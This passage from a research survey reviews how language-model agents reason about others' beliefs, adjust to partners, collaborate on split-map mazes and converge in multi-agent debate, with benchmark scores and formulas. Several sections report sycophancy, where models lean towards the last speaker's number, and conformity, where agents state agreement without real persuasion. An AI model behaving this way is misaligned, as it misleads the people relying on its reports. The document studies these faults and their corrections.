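| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
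| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

With extended reasoning, the average rose to 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. It rose further, to 83.2% and 85.8%, when the models only recorded who had seen what and a separate program worked out the nested beliefs. People who could not reread the stories got about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions right. Many of the errors in two smaller models came from stopping early and answering a question with fewer layers of belief.

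The shorter nine-state dialogue needed an agent at level 2, and the longer stalemate needed one at level 4. Levels and orders are different measures, but the scores suggest that a model answering directly could fail even the shorter dialogue, and that reasoning or a separate program would help with the longer one.

### Adjusting to a stronger or weaker partner

An agent also has to judge how deeply its partner reasons. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games in which each level of reasoning calls for a different move. In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, so a level-1 player asks for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on down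 to 50 at level 10.

When the prompt described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right move in 71 to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54%, mainly because it stopped one level short against higher-level opponents, though its individual steps were correct.

The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves. Even when those moves contained little randomness, accuracy varied by game, from 80–91% in the game above to less than 3% in a bargaining game. Against level-0 opponents, the models often identified the opponent's move correctly and then reasoned several steps too far. An agent that makes this mistake while exchanging beliefs would lose accuracy, as the level-2 listener in the previous section did when its partner only repeated itself.

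Some older models hardly adjust to what others do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights in a game where players contribute to a shared fund for ten rounds. People reduce their contributions when they see others give less, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models also did not cut their contributions in the last round, when a selfish player has nothing left to gain from cooperating. Teo cites Affonso's 2026 comparison of 25 models, in which models did stop cooperating in the final round, so the result for Qwen 2.5 may not hold for other models.

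The next table gives the status of each condition at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities work as beliefs | Largely met by the strongest models; coherence is much better within one chat than across chats | Smolin and Wilder: GPT-5.6 Terra, September 2026. Filbry and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, October 2026 |
| Private information | Met when agents have different documents or observations; not met by copies with the same prompt | Follows from the definition of a partition |
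| Common prior | Approximate for copies with matching prompts; unlikely for different models unless the prompt states the prior | Smolin and Wilder: Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, September 2026. Konigsberg's argument about training data |
| Bayesian updating | Nearly met on fully specified problems with reasoning or code; not met without them | Filbry and colleagues: Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, October 2026 |
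| Unpredictable revisions | Not met by older models; unsettled for current ones | He and colleagues: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and others, December 2025 |
| Honest, calibrated reports | Not met by small models; unsettled for the strongest, especially in conversation | *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*: models with 3 to 9 billion weights, April 2026 |
| Sufficient depth of reasoning | Poor beyond the first order in direct answers; better with reasoning or a separate program | You and colleagues: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and others, October 2026 |
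| Adjusting to the partner's depth | Mostly met when the prompt describes the partner; unreliable when the model must infer it | Zhang and Sarkar: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B and others, August 2026 |

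## Experiments in which trained agents exchange beliefs

Two trained agents can give the same answer after an exchange because each has learned something from the other, or because one has adopted the other's answer without learning anything. Comparing the accuracy of their first answers with that of their shared answer helps to tell these cases apart. If the agents had different evidence and exchanged it well, the shared answer should be right more often, whereas mere conformity increases agreement without increasing accuracy.

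### A task in which probabilities carry more than actions

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues compared agents that exchange probabilities with agents that tell each other only which action they prefer. Their simplest task, *chained parities*, has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and a row of hidden signs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A sees the first sign, the third and so on, and B sees the others. With three signs b₁, b₂ and b₃,

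P(action 1 is correct) = 1/2 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

Neither agent can calculate this alone. The table shows what they report if the signs are +1, −1 and +1.

| Round | Speaker | Report when agents exchange probabilities | Report when agents exchange actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0.55 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 0.45 | 1 |

In round 1, A knows b₁ and b₃. The last two terms both contain b₂, so for A they average zero, and A reports 0.70. B learns from this report that b₁ is +1, because A would have reported 0.30 if it were −1. B combines b₁ with b₂ and reports 0.55. A then learns that b₂ is −1, because B would have reported 0.85 if it were +1. A works out the last term and reports 0.45, so action 0 is the better choice.

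When the agents exchange only actions, A first names 1. B learns b₁ from this and privately moves to 0.55, which still favours action 1, so B names 1 too. B would also have named 1 at 0.85, so A learns nothing about b₂, stays at 0.70 and names 1 again. B names 1 because it is the better action given what B knows, not because B is deferring to A. The agents agree from the start and never use most of their evidence, as in the false consensus described earlier.

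With these weights, exchanging actions leads to the worse choice whenever b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, which happens a quarter of the time. The loss of accuracy is small because the better action is correct only 55% of the time in those cases. Overall, agents choose correctly 72.5% of the time when they exchange probabilities and 70% of the time when they exchange actions, the same accuracy A could achieve alone.

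Shi and colleagues prove that the pattern continues with more signs. Each probability reveals one new sign, as long as different signs always lead to different numbers, but actions never reveal more than the first sign if the first weight is larger than the second. As in the squared-error argument for Bayesian agents, each new probability lowers the mean squared error by the square of its difference from the previous probability. Here, that is the square of the newly revealed weight.

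To check that trained agents can learn this, the researchers used small *transformers*, the kind of neural network behind language models. The task had 30 signs and two million examples. They trained a new network from scratch for each of five rounds, so any improvement between rounds could come only from the messages. Error followed the predicted curve when the networks exchanged probabilities and, also as predicted, stopped falling when they exchanged actions.

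### Distorted reports and how to correct them

These results assume that each agent reports its exact posterior. Shi and colleagues also modelled two faults that researchers have often found in language models. One is misplaced confidence, and the other is *sycophancy*, which here means leaning towards the last speaker's number. They write a distorted report as

report = 1/2 + c × (posterior − 1/2) + λ × (previous report − 1/2).

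The agent is overconfident if c is above 1 and too cautious if c is below 1. A positive λ moves the agent's report towards what the other agent has just said.

Suppose B has a c of 0.5 and a λ of 1, and A has just reported 0.70. B then reports 0.725 if its posterior is 0.55, and 0.875 if its posterior is 0.85. If A expects to hear either 0.55 or 0.85 and picks whichever is closer to B's report, it will read 0.725 as 0.85 and get b₂ wrong.

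The information is still there, however, because B's two possible reports differ. In past cases where A said 0.70 and B said 0.725, action 1 was correct 55% of the time, so anyone with a record of such cases can recover B's posterior. Shi and colleagues use this idea to correct the reports in each round:

1. The agents run the round on cases where the correct action is known, which produces a set of raw forecasts.
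2. A small network learns to predict the correct action from just two inputs, the speaker's raw forecast and the corrected forecast from the round before.
3. The network's output replaces the raw forecast as the message to the other agent, and the procedure moves to the next round.

With enough data, this restores conversation calibration and recovers the exact posterior in the chained-parity task for any λ and any c above zero. The proof assumes that the previous message was correct. If c were zero, B's report would depend only on what A had said, so no correction could recover B's evidence from it.

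### Small networks in a maze

Shi and colleagues then moved to a more natural task. Two agents must cross a maze of 6 by 6 squares, about 30% of them walls, from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each agent sees a random half of the squares, and together they see the whole maze. Before every move they exchange four messages about which way to go, then make the move the last speaker prefers. There is only one correct path, and one wrong move ends the attempt.

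Small transformers trained on two million examples solved more mazes with each round when they exchanged probabilities, but further rounds did not help when they exchanged actions. On one difficult move, agent A at first assigned a probability of 49% to moving right and 39% to moving down, the correct move. Agent B assigned 89% to moving down, and A then raised its own probability for that move to 99% because B's half of the map contained something A could not see.

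Shi and colleagues next deliberately distorted the reports, and performance fell from round to round instead of rising. They compared two corrections, one that used only the current report and one that also used the previous report. When the only distortion was misplaced confidence, the first correction recovered much of the lost performance, although its small errors built up over the conversation. When the agents also leaned towards the last speaker, the second correction recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

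### Language models in the same maze

The same paper tested four of OpenAI's language models on 30 mazes with 10 attempts each. They were GPT-5, two small versions of GPT-5.4 (mini and nano) and the older GPT-4.1-mini. In each conversation, a model talked to another copy of itself. Each copy's prompt contained its half of the map, the moves so far, the other copy's last message and an instruction to hurry.

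When the models stated probabilities instead of only actions, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded slightly more often, while the other three succeeded about as often or less often. Correcting the probabilities with a small network trained on 100 other mazes improved the results for all four models. After four rounds, the average success rate was at least double the rate with uncorrected probabilities.

A modest improvement in the accuracy of each move can double the success rate, because every path has at least ten moves and all of them must be right. If mistakes on different moves are independent, raising the accuracy of each move from 80% to 86% increases success on a ten-move path from 11% to 22%.

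Some of the gain also had little to do with communication. The goal is always at the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore tried a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with an even split between down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rule did about as well as the trained correction, so most of that model's gain may have come from learning which moves are rare. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, which is some evidence that it also made the exchange more informative.

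Shi and colleagues also measured conversation calibration, and the correction improved it for every model. But their measure groups a few hundred moves by both agents' probabilities for all four directions, so there are very many possible groups. In a group with only one move, the measure is just the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The improvement may therefore partly reflect better accuracy rather than better calibration.

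They also tried sampling ten answers from a model, instead of asking it for probabilities, and sending the other copy the share that favoured each move. For GPT-4.1-mini, this worked better than stated probabilities and about as well as corrected ones, but it took ten times as many responses. For GPT-5.4-nano, it was no better than stated probabilities, and the sampled answers were very overconfident except when all ten agreed.

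When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full responses, including any explanation, their success rate was close to zero, even though GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of the mazes when it can see the whole map. So a message with more information may be less useful if the recipient cannot extract what it needs. Both models are small, though, and each saw only the last message, so stronger models with a full transcript might do better.

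### When agents may say anything

The maze task comes from an earlier study, *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). Two models, each with half of the map, could exchange up to 50 messages in any form they liked. They had to agree on each move before making it. A third model read the transcript and extracted the agreed route. A pair's score was the share of the distance to the goal that it covered, so pairs could earn partial credit, unlike in the later study.

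Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models under three conditions. In the first, one model saw the complete map. In the second, one model saw both half-maps. In the third, two copies of the model had one half-map each. Comparing the second and third conditions shows how much worse the models do when they have to communicate, because the same information is available in both.

Half of the models solved the complete maze almost every time. About a third did noticeably worse with two half-maps. Nearly all did even worse when working with a copy of themselves, and small models made by compressing a larger one often declined the most.

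Many failures came from misunderstanding rather than missing evidence. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one copy gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start and goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so nothing exposed the mistake. The agreement theorems assume that each agent knows what the other would have said in every state, so a message cannot be misunderstood in this way. A list of four probabilities, one for each direction, is also much harder to misread.

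OpenAI's o3 usually began by proposing a coordinate system, describing its squares and asking for the missing ones. GPT-4.1-mini only explained what the symbols on the map meant. When the two worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, because whichever model spoke second partly copied the style of the first. This is conformity in how to talk rather than in what to believe, and it helped when the first speaker had a good system. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved a conversation between two weaker models, even though o3 had seen only half of the map. Bringing o3 in later helped less.

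In this task, an agent that gives way to a wrong objection produces agreement without any exchange of information. Grok 3 Mini, one of the best partners, tended not to give way. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected to a move, Grok 3 Mini restated the information both had about the map and asked again, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then corrected itself. Less disagreement did not mean better teamwork. Two copies of one model had 40% lower odds of a conflict than two different models, but still did much worse than one model working alone. Strong and medium models also disagreed with their partners more often than weak ones did.

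### Debate about the same question

In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They usually have the same prompt, so no agent has private observations to share. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared such debates with a majority vote on the first answers. They used five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. In the debates it includes, every agent saw every other agent's answer, and the final answer was also chosen by majority vote.

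| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Arithmetic accounts for much of this difference. A vote among Qwen's first answers was right on 99% of the arithmetic questions, and two rounds of debate reduced this to 76%. On the other six sets, Qwen's average is almost the same without debate (73.2%) as after two rounds (73.4%). For Llama, the vote without debate is still ahead on those six sets, by about 2.5 percentage points.

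Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which each agent has a count for each possible answer. It gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer. Suppose all five agents start with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answer correctly, which raises the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves the share at 60%. The share may rise or fall in any one debate, but the expected share never changes.

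The share is therefore a martingale, as described in the previous section. A Bayesian's estimate is also a martingale, but from the point of view of an agent who doesn't know the truth. In Choi and colleagues' model, the probability of the correct answer is a martingale even for an observer who knows which answer is correct. Such an observer should expect real evidence to raise that probability. With the two 80% tests from an earlier section, for example, when the event happens, the average probability that the agents give it rises from 0.50 to 0.68 after one test and to 0.76 after both.

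The agents in the model therefore converge without learning anything about the question. They treat each other's answers as new evidence, although all the answers come from the same distribution. This suggests how debate can harm a vote. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they first talk until they all give the same answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time, the vote is no more accurate than a single agent.

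Choi and colleagues report that individual agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over the rounds, as the model predicts. The theorem requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it hears from, which holds for identical agents that all hear one another. The model does not easily explain the arithmetic results. After three rounds, the vote was right on only 67% of the arithmetic questions, while a single Qwen agent scored 81%. Those debates seem to have led agents away from correct answers.

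Making agents conform more sometimes improved on ordinary debate. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and in another, it copied the majority 30% of the time. After five rounds, these versions raised Qwen's average accuracy from about 71% to 75% and 76%, respectively. Neither beat the 76.9% from voting without debate, because the majority they followed was already available at the start. When Choi and colleagues instead stopped agents from abandoning correct answers, which requires knowing which answers are correct, the average rose to 83%.

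### What can make debate better than a vote

The martingale result assumes that agents count answers without judging them. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let each agent add a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer. Suppose three agents give the correct answer with a confidence of 8, and two give a wrong one with a confidence of 4. The correct answer has 60% of the votes but 75% of the total confidence, so agents that weigh answers by confidence tend to move towards it. The scores are informative because each agent can partly assess how reliable its own answer is.

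This works only if confidence tends to be higher for correct answers, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the models with rewards for calibrated confidence scores and correct final answers, so that they would also learn to use each other's scores. They also started each debate from a more varied set of answers by sampling extra answers and choosing as many different ones as possible. Their methods did better than ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions.

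The case for variety is less straightforward than the case for confidence. Suppose six of ten sampled answers are correct and the other four include three different wrong answers. A set of four different answers then contains only one correct answer, so the correct share falls from 60% to 25%, which would hurt agents that only count answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that variety helps, but their proof relies heavily on the assumption that the chance of success never falls as the number of different answers rises. This assumption is plausible when a correct answer might otherwise be missing and the agents can recognise it.

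Other recent work also treats the ability to recognise a good answer as important. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale account alongside a rival in which one strong correct response raises the expected accuracy of the next round. *When Debate Helps* (2026) finds that practical debates can depart from the martingale pattern, and that they gain more when the first answers leave more room for a correct proposal to win. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training makes each agent better at privately criticising what it reads, so the probability of the correct answer drifts upward.

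These accounts are compatible. An agent that cannot find a solution, such as a mathematical proof, may still be able to check one. It can then learn from another agent's reasoning even though both started with the same question. A perfect Bayesian could not learn this way, because it would already know everything that follows from its evidence.

### Telling agents to trust one another

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) changed how willing agents were to agree without changing what they knew about the question. They added statements to the prompts about how the agents regarded one another. These statements were positive, negative or neutral, and concerned attitude (how favourably an agent views another), trust (how far it believes the other's claims) or influence (how it responds to the other's opinions). In a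 further condition, the prompts had no such statements.

Three different models answered each question and then revised their answers twice after reading the others'. The clearest results come from a team of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B and Mixtral 8x22B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The next table compares negative and positive statements about influence, for questions where the agents disagreed at first.

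| Outcome | Negative statements | Positive statements |
|---|---|---|
| No consensus | 66.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct consensus | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Wrong consensus | 11.2% | 32.0% |

Positive statements more than doubled the rate of consensus, from 33.8% to 76.9%, but the share of consensuses that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. Correct consensus became about twice as common, and wrong consensus almost three times as common. Since the statements contained no evidence about the questions, the increase in agreement must come from how the agents treated each other's answers. The increase may not all be blind conformity, because an agent told to take others seriously may also pay more attention to a good argument.

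The agents rarely adopted a correct minority's answer. When two agents began with the same wrong answer and the third disagreed, all three ended up with the correct answer less than 5% of the time, whether the statements were positive or negative. Correct majorities also rarely turned into a wrong consensus. The statements were in the prompts from the first answer onwards, so the two columns cover somewhat different sets of questions and are not perfectly comparable.

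The effect also depended on the models. For a team of three small GPT models, positive statements led to more consensus than negative ones in only one of six comparisons on questions with a correct answer. Across both teams, final accuracy was lower with positive statements than with no statement in 10 of 12 comparisons. Even telling the agents that their relations were neutral lowered both consensus and accuracy in all 12. Shen and colleagues recommend leaving out such statements when accuracy is the goal, unless tests show that they help.

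Being more willing to agree can help when the goal is coordination. In a simulated fishery, agents that took too many fish destroyed the stock for everyone. Groups of three agents generally sustained the fishery better with positive statements than with negative ones. Whether positive statements were better than none depended on the model.

### How agreement builds up over many conversations

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied questions with no correct answer, such as whether a manager should put a company's goal ahead of avoiding harm. They gave two copies of a model opposite personas, so that the copies would start on different sides, and had them argue for ten rounds. They tested Ministral 3 14B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B on up to 300 scenarios from each of five collections, and analysed the conversations that began in disagreement.

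Individual conversations varied a great deal, but a simple model described the average well. Let r be the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees in the next round, and s the chance that an agreeing pair disagrees in the next round. If these chances stay the same throughout, the share of pairs in agreement after t rounds is

r/(r + s) × [1 − (1 − r − s)^t].

For example, if r is 0.15 and s is 0.05, half of the pairs will agree after five rounds, and the share will approach 75% in the long run. Simhi and colleagues estimated r and s from some of the conversations and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for a model that predicts the same rate of agreement in every round. Using the last two rounds instead of one reduced the error only to 6.3 points.

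The formula predicts how quickly agreement spreads but doesn't explain why it spreads. If 15% of disagreeing pairs come to agree in each round, the curve is the same whether an agent in each of those pairs heard a convincing argument or gave in without one. The agents had no private observations, and because the questions have no correct answers, measuring accuracy would not show which happened.

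Simhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model was agreeing with its partner. After a model switched to its partner's side, its internal activity still differed from that of models that had agreed from the start, but the difference shrank over the following turns. The models also hedged more after switching.

This would be expected if models sometimes state agreement before they have fully changed their position, which would be a form of conformity. Another possible explanation is that a model that has just switched still has its earlier arguments for the other side in its prompt, and these may affect its internal activity even if its new answer reflects a real change. A more direct test of the two explanations would give some agents relevant private evidence and measure whether the others switch more often when that evidence is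 good.
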